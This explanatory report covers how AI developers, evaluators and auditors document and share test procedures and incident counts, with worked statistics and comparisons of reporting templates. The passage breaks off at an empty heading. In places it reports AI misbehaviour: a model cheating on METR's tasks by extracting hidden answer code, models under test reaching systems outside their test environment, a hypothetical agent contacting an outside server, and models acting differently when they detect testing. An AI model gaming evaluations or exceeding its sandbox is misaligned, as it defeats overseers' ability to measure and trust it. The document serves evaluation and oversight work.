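# Sharing evaluation and incident-reporting methods among AI developers and outside auditors

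## What does it mean to share evaluation and incident-reporting methods?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody authorised. They publish some of the results in a report released with the model, often called a "system card". They also disclose some incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorisation.

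Evaluation scores and incident counts are hard to interpret on their own. Two developers can report the same score after running different tests, and a developer can report fewer incidents than last year because its staff searched less thoroughly. Sharing methods means letting other people see how a result was produced. For a test, this means sharing the evaluation procedure, which includes everything another team would need to rerun it. For incidents, it means sharing the rules staff used to find, classify and count them. The audience may be the general public, other developers, or a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement.

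### How the practice began

The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a one-to-two-page record to accompany every released machine-learning model. Their two examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of abusive comments. Their main worry was that such systems make more errors on some groups of people than on others, so the card had sections for intended use, metrics, evaluation data and results for each group. The card also covered evaluation procedures from the start, but it did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

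Governments then took up the practice for much larger models. In the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023, whose text OpenAI republished, leading developers promised to publish a report for each significant new model. Each report would include the safety evaluations they had conducted, but would cover dangerous capabilities only as far as was "responsible to publicly disclose". The developers also promised to disclose their procedures for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and to work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced further commitments by 16 companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a policy archive's copy of the text, allows companies to withhold information from the public because of risk or commercial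 sensitivity. Companies should give the details they cannot publish to trusted actors, such as their home governments.

At an earlier summit, at Bletchley in England, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems outside the test environment, and both companies have since said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. That September, they and four other companies signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

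### One test, from threat model to system card

An invented example shows how much can go into producing a single published number. Its steps roughly follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies.

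The developer starts from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm with the model's help. Here the worry is a person with textbook knowledge of biology but no laboratory experience, who wants to work with a dangerous pathogen and keeps failing. The testing team narrows this to something it can measure, which is how well the model diagnoses a failed laboratory procedure. A reader of the system card normally learns the general area of risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers already withhold the details of biological and chemical threat models to prevent misuse.

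The tasks come next, in this case 100 questions that each describe a failed procedure and ask for the cause in free text. The outsider might see the question set's name and perhaps a sample item. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), reports that developers often use privately built tests with little documentation, or change a public test without clearly explaining how. It mentions a real case similar to this invented one, in which OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, but asked them as open questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also changed what a score means.

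The team then fixes the exact model version and its settings. These include the temperature (how much randomness goes into each answer), the maximum length of an answer, and whether the model's safeguards are on, which matters because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The outsider usually sees little more than the model's name. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 public results from leaderboards, papers and company reports and checked each for the few settings needed to rerun the test. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. On 180 model–benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, developers supplied 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders only 16.6%. The sample is small, and the developers' zero may partly reflect details that were in a PDF but never entered in the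 database.

The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory during the test. In the example, it passes on each question, offers a search tool for scientific papers and saves the answer. The harness matters far more in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. For those tests, Reuel and colleagues found that the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits were empty in every record.

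Elicitation means trying to draw out the model's best performance. The team tries different instructions on some of the questions and keeps the rest unseen for the final run, because tuning the prompt on the final questions would inflate the score. With 100 questions, it might use 5 for first experiments, 70 for tuning and 25 for the result, which fits the network's rule of thumb. According to the guide, mixing these sets is among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues write that an outsider often cannot tell from a typical model report whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that got in the way.

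Here the grader, which marks answers as correct or incorrect, is a second AI model with a marking scheme. The team should check a sample of its grades against human judgement. If it fails one correct answer in ten and passes no wrong ones, a true success rate of 69% would be measured as 62%. A reader who knows only that the grading was automatic cannot correct for this error.

Finally, the team computes a score. The model answers each of the 25 questions ten times and gets 155 of 250 answers right, or 62%. If a question counts as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds, the same answers give 21 out of 25, or 84%. The 62% score is also uncertain. If the success rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error is 0.35/√25 = 0.07, and a 95% interval runs from about 48% to 76%.

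The system card then reports only that the model scored 62% on laboratory troubleshooting, below the expert baseline of 70%, and does not reach the threshold of concern. The published figures are accurate, but the card omits that the interval around the score includes 70%, that the grader's errors account for nearly the whole gap, and that the relevant figure is 84% if the imagined misuser needs only one good answer in ten attempts.

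### One incident, from detection to report

Incident figures also depend on method. Suppose the same developer lets an AI agent fix faulty code inside a closed network, and the agent sometimes contacts a server outside it. The developer can count only the cases that someone notices. If staff review a tenth of all agent sessions and find three such cases, the true number is probably closer to thirty. If they review twice as many sessions the next year, the count will roughly double with no change in the agent's behaviour.

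Someone then has to classify the event. If the outside server refused the connection, one developer might record an incident and another a near miss, which is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or did no harm. Developers could also count forty attempts in one session as forty incidents or as one. The total means little without a denominator, such as the number of sessions.

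Reporting rules determine who is told about an incident and how soon. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must track and document serious incidents and report them to regulators by deadlines that depend on severity, such as two days when critical infrastructure is affected, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A count such as "three incidents this year" does not show the public the decisions behind it.

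### Results, methods, models and records

Discussions of transparency often conflate publishing an evaluation result with publishing the method behind it. A published result gives readers a score, such as 62%. Publishing the method as well tells them the question format, the settings, the marking scheme and the rule for combining attempts, so they can judge how informative the score is.

Access to the model lets an outsider test it. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word it produces. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access, information about the model and time to test it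 as separate matters, because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. They note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Internal records are the logs of every run (including discarded ones), the incident files and the notes on who decided what. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad finding. A better-written system card would not help much with this, so someone independent has to look at the records.

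None of these replaces the others. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate a result, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, a private harness or private questions. An evaluator with a week of access but no description of the method might run a similar test, get 50%, and be unable to explain the difference from 62%. An auditor who has read the logs can vouch for the published sentence without revealing any questions. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the developer gives the details to an independent body and prints that body's statement in the report.

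### Who wants a shared method, and for what

The general public, including customers, investors, insurers, journalists and legislators, mostly wants to interpret results, and few of these people will ever rerun a test. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations. Mainly those in policy wanted enough documentation to make sense of a score, and all the policy participants also wanted to know who had reported the result. Nearly all the technical evaluators asked whether they could rerun the test. Twelve interviews is a small sample, but the two needs are distinct, because a report can list every setting and still leave a reader unsure what the score means for a decision.

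Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models, need a developer's method to replicate its results. They include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risk. Once they can reproduce the developer's result, they can change one thing at a time and see whether the result holds.

Outside auditors want verification. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, evaluation as measuring or analysing some property of a system or company, and auditing as systematically examining an organisation's records, technology and claims to give others assurance. An auditor of the invented test would ask whether the 25 final questions stayed unseen until the end. The same organisation can act as evaluator and auditor, and the distinction may become even less clear now that Anthropic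 has agreed to give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says outside assessors can help a developer by confirming its safety claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing its expertise. A developer that knows how a competitor ran a test can also work out whether the competitor's lower risk figure reflects a safer model or an easier test.

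Government institutes test models from several companies, so comparison matters most to them. The network behind the 2026 guide has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British institute, UK AISI, expects common guidance to make evaluations easier to compare.

A test designed to compare models may not show a developer what it needs to know about its own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always score models the same way, but to choose prompts and settings to suit the test's purpose. An institute ranking five companies' models has a reason to use one prompt for all of them. A developer asking how dangerous its model could become in skilled hands should use whatever prompt draws the strongest performance from it. Both tests are sound, but they can give different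 scores for the same model. If the method is published, readers can tell which kind of test produced a score, but scores from the two kinds are still not comparable. Reuel and colleagues found that results differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 sets reported by more than one organisation, though some of that may be chance because the threshold ignores sampling error. For 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

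## What would a fully published evaluation procedure contain?

Developers and evaluators have not settled on one format for recording an evaluation procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for chemical and biological question sets, is the most detailed of the main proposals for tests of dangerous capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a single test normally has to meet 22 or 23. A report earns half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for giving the complete information. The criteria cover most of the fields below, but there is no separate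 criterion for the harness or for conflicts of interest.

### Purpose and tasks

The record starts with the purpose of the test and the threat model behind it. McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to name the type of actor, the route to misuse and the capability that would help. The developer should also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" that capability. In one of their sample entries, novices with undergraduate science training score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer treats a model score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so more testing is needed. Without this entry, a reader could not tell how worrying a score of 65% is.

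A fully published procedure would also describe the intended user, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED) in the international evaluation network's series. A test can represent an ordinary user who asks once, or a determined person who asks for the same thing in hundreds of different ways. A low score for the first user is weak evidence of what the score would be for the second.

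For the tasks, McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of questions, their format and the scoring method. If the team used only part of a longer test, the report should give the full length and explain how the team chose the questions. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a high score came from choosing easy questions. The report should also include a sample question and say whether it is typical. In another sample entry, the developer blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but states that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can then judge how hard the test is without learning anything dangerous.

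ISED adds the date of the questions and whether they are public. Public questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the answers instead of working them out. If the record omits these details, a reader cannot tell which happened.

### Model version and settings

A fully published procedure would state which version of a model the team tested, because the model's public name does not fully identify it. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. A score labeled only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could describe either. If it came from the version with safeguards, it would show what an ordinary user can get from the model, but not what someone could get by bypassing the safeguards.

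The company that hosts the model can also affect the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One host might store the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory, or accept shorter inputs. Answers can also vary between runs at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the host groups requests. An outsider who gets 60% where the developer got 62% therefore may not have found an error. To investigate a larger gap, the outsider needs to know the host and the settings.

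### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the harness. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the model's actions with those of human players, so a score of 60% does not mean the model completed 60% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same non-public games on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had used two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

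The two headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% came from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". At "max", the score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. The effort setting also mattered much more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six levels, than with the Provider Adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. Readers who know the effort level therefore still need to know the harness to interpret a score.

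Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

OpenAI had raised the issue two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which traced GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI staff kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its own models, but ARC Prize's September runs point in the same direction.

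Many people then compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The news site TNW did the same in its launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the two harnesses.

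A useful harness entry would list the instructions, the tools, what the model can remember, and the limits on time, actions and input length. Publishing the code is better, because a short description can easily omit a detail such as the 175,000-character cut-off. ARC Prize, for example, keeps its testing code in a public repository.

### Elicitation

The ARC-AGI-3 case also shows that poor elicitation can understate a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, and its developer raised that score almost threefold without retraining the model.

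The international network's guide asks evaluators to record each change they make to prompts or settings, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including for versions they discard. They are also asked to document any attempts to get past the model's safeguards. A reader can use the record of changes to judge whether the team stopped too early. If the last three changes each added five points, more work would probably have raised the score further. If they added nothing, the final score is more likely to be close to what the model can do, at least with that general approach. If a report says only that the team "optimised the prompt", the reader can't tell which was the case.

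### Attempts and the scoring rule

Even an exact average doesn't show how a model performs when it gets several attempts at each question. Suppose models A and B both succeed on 20% of attempts. Model A always solves the same fifth of the questions and never solves the others, while model B has a one-in-five chance on every question at each attempt. After ten attempts per question, A has still solved only 20% of the questions, while B has solved 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, at least once.

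Someone worried about a persistent attacker should therefore worry much more about B. A company that needs an agent to work every time would prefer A, since B would almost never succeed ten times in a row. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' work on the reliability of agents to the US standards agency. The record should give the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and, if possible, the results for each question.

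The scoring rule also has to cover cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

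The estimate depends heavily on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

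How METR treats cheating also changes how the model compares with others. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate for Sol is more than twenty times as long. If METR had published only one number without its rule for treating cheating, readers could not have known that the ranking depended on that rule.

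### The grader

Readers can correct a score for grading mistakes if the developer publishes two error rates. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the grader wrongly fails, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it wrongly passes. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate will be

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

and a reader can reverse this to get

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b).

Developers sometimes have only an overall agreement rate, such as "the grader matched human experts 95% of the time". This isn't enough to correct the measured score, which is five points too low if every mistake is a correct answer marked wrong, but accurate if the grader marks equal numbers of correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct.

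Adding questions to a test does not correct a grader's consistent errors. ISED gives the example of an AI grader that counts how often a model refuses a request and consistently misclassifies some answers. A longer test would give a more precise refusal rate, but it would still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the model they used as a grader, describe any changes to it, and state whether they compared it with human graders or other automated ones. For human graders, they ask who the graders were and how often they agreed.

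### The human baseline

Developers often compare a model's score with a "human baseline", a term that can mean several things. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level of a game, it then took the median number of actions among players who completed that level, so the baseline excludes players who tried and failed.

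ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true, because a game counts as solvable if some people solve it, and the score also depends on how many actions they take. A reader told only that a model "matched humans" cannot tell whether it matched the average tester or the successful ones.

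McCaslin and colleagues also want to know how the developer recruited its participants and got them to perform well. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. Unpaid volunteers might have produced a lower human baseline. If no human comparison is feasible, the developer should explain why and offer another reference point, such as an earlier model.

### Uncertainty

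ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the same result:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed success rate (0.83), *n* is the number of questions (100) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 0.818 and the half-width is 0.073, so the interval runs from 74.5% to 89.1%. The formula also works when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task, the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. However, the Wilson formula assumes one attempt at each of 100 unrelated questions, so it does not suit an average over repeated attempts.

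Now suppose a second model gets 87 of 100 questions right. Its interval runs from 79% to 92% and overlaps with the first. Overlap is only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. A direct test divides the difference by its standard error. The average success rate is 0.85, so

z = (0.87 − 0.83) / √(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.04 / 0.0505 ≈ 0.8.

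The usual requirement is a value of at least 1.96. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 43% of comparisons. A developer would need about 1,250 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference at the 1.96 threshold.

This calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated. If both models answered the same questions, a paired test can do better. It ignores the questions on which both succeeded or both failed, and looks only at those where they differed. If the second model alone solved *b* questions and the first alone solved *c*, then McNemar's test gives

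z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The difference *b − c* is 4 in this example, but the totals do not determine how many questions the models disagreed on. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 26, perhaps 15 to 11, and *z* would again be about 0.8. If they mostly struggled with the same hard questions, the split might be 4 to 0. That gives *z* = 2, but an exact calculation is safer with so few disagreements. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so 100 questions would still be too few to rule out chance.

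With 400 questions and the same percentages, the choice of test can change the conclusion. The unpaired test gives *z* ≈ 1.6, which falls short of statistical significance. If the models disagreed on 32 questions and the second won 24 of them, the paired test gives *z* = 16/√32 ≈ 2.8, which is strong evidence that the second model is better. If a developer publishes a list of question numbers with a pass or fail for each model, outsiders can run the paired test without seeing the questions.

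Question-level results have other uses. In its technical report AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 models on three public benchmarks with a statistical method that also estimates how difficult each question is. NIST says this method measures uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches that do not use regression.

### Limitations and conflicts of interest

A test may measure the wrong thing, and confidence intervals do not account for that possibility. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations, and it does not treat Astra's near-perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The international network's guide asks evaluators to report any case in which a model mentions being tested, but cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

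McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to report how it reached its conclusion, including what evidence would have proved that conclusion wrong, whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation, and how much time staff had to study the results before release. If staff had only an afternoon, readers might reasonably doubt that the test could have changed the release decision.

ISED's minimum list includes the evaluator's relationship with the developer. METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol gives an example of such a disclosure. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the note. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public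 information.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) also ask how the developer chose the auditor, who paid, and what access and resources the auditor had. The 20 evaluation reports they reviewed covered these two areas least. Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers decide which results most need independent confirmation, although a conflict does not make a result false and readers cannot adjust a score for it as they can for grading errors.

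### What preregistration would add

Preregistration means writing down the plan before collecting the data. Under the international network's definition for AI evaluation, staff should review and approve the experiments, and even the draft reports of the results, before they set up the model for testing. This makes it harder for the developer to choose a method after seeing which one gives the most convenient answer.

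Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold of concern. One run then has about an even chance of scoring below it. If the team runs four versions of the test and can choose which to report, the chance that at least one scores below the threshold is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. The versions would probably share questions and settings, which would lower that figure, but it would still be higher than for a single run. A plan registered before testing would specify the main version, the threshold and how to treat failed runs.

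Elicitation makes it harder to register a test plan in advance, because the team cannot know the best prompt before it starts. The team can still register how it will search for prompts, how much effort it will spend, and which questions it will reserve for the final run. An outside body should hold a dated copy of the plan, since a developer could otherwise run several tests and reveal only one plan.

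Under its standard rule for handling cheating, METR's main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The model cheated so often that METR did not trust this estimate. Preregistration would not have solved that problem, because METR already had the rule.

### How the main templates compare

The proposals differ mainly in which part of the record they treat in detail.

| Template | Main strength | Main gap |
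|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Threat model, grading, human baseline and interpretation of a single test | Covers only chemical and biological question sets; no checklist item on conflicts of interest |
| Draft AI 800-2, by NIST | Choosing, running, analysing and reporting automated benchmarks | Does not cover other kinds of evaluation |
| Audit Cards, by Staufer and colleagues | The auditor's identity, access, payment and independent review | Leaves much of the technical detail to other templates |
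| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Identifying the exact test behind a score and flagging missing settings | Depends on what others have published; omits most decisions made before or during a run |
| Canadian guidance, by ISED | Purpose, uncertainty, conflicts of interest and what to withhold | Gives general principles without a detailed form |

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, gives credit only for what appears in the model report itself, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. Reuel and colleagues doubt that evaluators will fill in another form, so Evaluation Cards gathers data automatically from many sources. It traces each score through up to five levels: the family of tests, any combined index, the individual benchmark, the part of that benchmark and the metric. In the paper's example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced section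 of MATH-500, as reported by one index. This prevents false comparisons between tests with similar names, but it cannot recover settings that nobody published.

Staufer and colleagues add that, for every entry, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. They also suggest saying when a result will go out of date, for instance after substantial further training.

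Draft AI 800-2, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff. The international network based its own guide on the draft but left out the interpretation of results, which many readers need most. ISED cites CAISI's template for evaluation reports as an example of a format it expects to become more common, but warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming. In July 2026, NIST released a separate draft with templates for public AI documentation.

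None of these is enough alone. STREAM is probably the best base for a dangerous-capability test, because its criteria are specific enough for two people to score the same report and compare their answers. A developer would need to add a full description of the harness, the grader's two error rates, question-level results, and the access and conflict-of-interest entries from Audit Cards.

### A completed record

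The system card for the invented troubleshooting test gave only the score, the expert baseline and the conclusion. A developer that filled in every field could publish the following record without revealing the questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and threat model | Measures whether the model can diagnose failed biology procedures. The concern is a person with textbook knowledge, no laboratory experience and time to keep trying. |
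| Decision rule | An outside institute received the plan on 1 March, before the final run. The test rules out expert-level skill only if the whole 95% interval for the corrected average score is below 70%. |
| Tasks | 100 private free-text questions by six biologists; a second biologist checked each answer. 5 for first experiments, 70 for tuning, 25 for the final run, split at random. One redacted sample question, of average difficulty. |
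| Model and settings | Release candidate of 3 March on the developer's own servers. Temperature 1.0, highest reasoning effort, safeguards off. |
| Harness | Version 2.1. One search tool for scientific papers, at most 20 searches per attempt, no memory between attempts. Outside evaluators can obtain the code. |
| Elicitation | 14 prompt versions. The score on the tuning questions rose from 48% to 63%; the last four versions added one point in total. No extra training. |
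| Attempts and scoring | Ten attempts per question. Main result: average over all attempts. Second result: share of questions with at least one correct answer. No attempts excluded; no cheating found in the logs. |
| Grader | A separate AI model with a marking scheme. Biologists checked 200 of its grades: it failed 12 of 120 correct answers and passed none of 80 wrong ones. |
| Human baseline | 12 biologists with at least three years of laboratory work answered the same 25 questions once each, with internet access and hourly pay. Average 70%, 95% interval 62% to 78%. |
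| Results | Average 62%, interval 48% to 76%. Corrected for grading errors: 69%, interval 54% to 84%. At least one correct answer: 21 of 25 questions, or 84%, interval 65% to 94%. Question-level results attached. |
| Limitations | Only 25 final questions. Written diagnosis is easier than laboratory work. The correction treats the grader's error rates as exact. The 84% figure fits a persistent user better than the average does. |
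| Conflicts of interest | The developer designed, ran and paid for the test. Staff had eight working days to review the results before release. No outside team has repeated it. |
| Conclusion | The test does not rule out expert-level skill, because the corrected interval extends above 70%. The developer will run further tests. |

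## How much do developers publish, and what do they have reason to withhold?

Developers' reports usually contain much less than the completed record above. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to compare, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was.

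For most tests, two of the three authors scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral about which details matter.

Even for the best-documented tests, the reports met at most about half of the criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to ProtocolQA, the test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The three reports did better in combination, with 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly met by one or more of them.

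Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work with viruses. Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but no expert scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A reader needs both to judge whether a model's score really differs from the experts' scores.

No report met the other seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question, a full description of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

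### What the missing details change

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved, but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because on the virology test the experts had to find every correct answer, while the model only had to choose one.

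That difference in format also affects the results for o3. OpenAI used the single-answer version of the virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires test-takers to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it hadn't followed the recommendation. OpenAI did explain clearly how it had changed ProtocolQA.

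Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons as covering knowledge of such weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". The report gave no sample question, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a process, two abilities that would imply very different levels of risk.

### Are the reports getting better?

The Audit Cards study covers more reports in less detail. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, from October 2023 to February 2025, on nine components. They gave a component 0 if the report left it out, 1 if the information was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest for describing their limitations (1.30) and what they had tested (1.25).

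The two weakest areas were the evaluators' access and resources, and how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. Access and resources averaged 0.35, with only seven reports describing them and none doing so comprehensively. Selection and pay averaged 0.15, with only three reports including any information, mostly about the people hired for human baselines. No report stated when its results would go out of date. These scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed it.

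Brundage and colleagues write that, "by some analyses", reporting quality has declined. They cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and a survey of how developers and outsiders evaluate AI's effects on society, both of which cover much more than tests for dangerous capabilities. Reed and colleagues have the impression that model reports have become more detailed, but they did not measure this. Both groups could be right if developers now write more about biological tests and less about other matters.

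The Audit Cards scores show no trend over time. The first ten reports published average 0.87 and the last ten 0.86. This is weak evidence because the two halves come from different mixes of organisations.

Developers' promises are also vague. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the strongest existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for an outsider to check whether a company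 kept its word. The study assessed written commitments, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires.

All of these studies cover documents from 2025 or earlier, and current system cards may be more complete. Reed and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues examined different kinds of document, and both found that developers often leave out things that at least one competitor has already published. Companies' circumstances differ, so these developers may have good reasons for the omissions, but the pattern makes a general claim that disclosure is impossible hard to believe.

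### Details that could help an attacker

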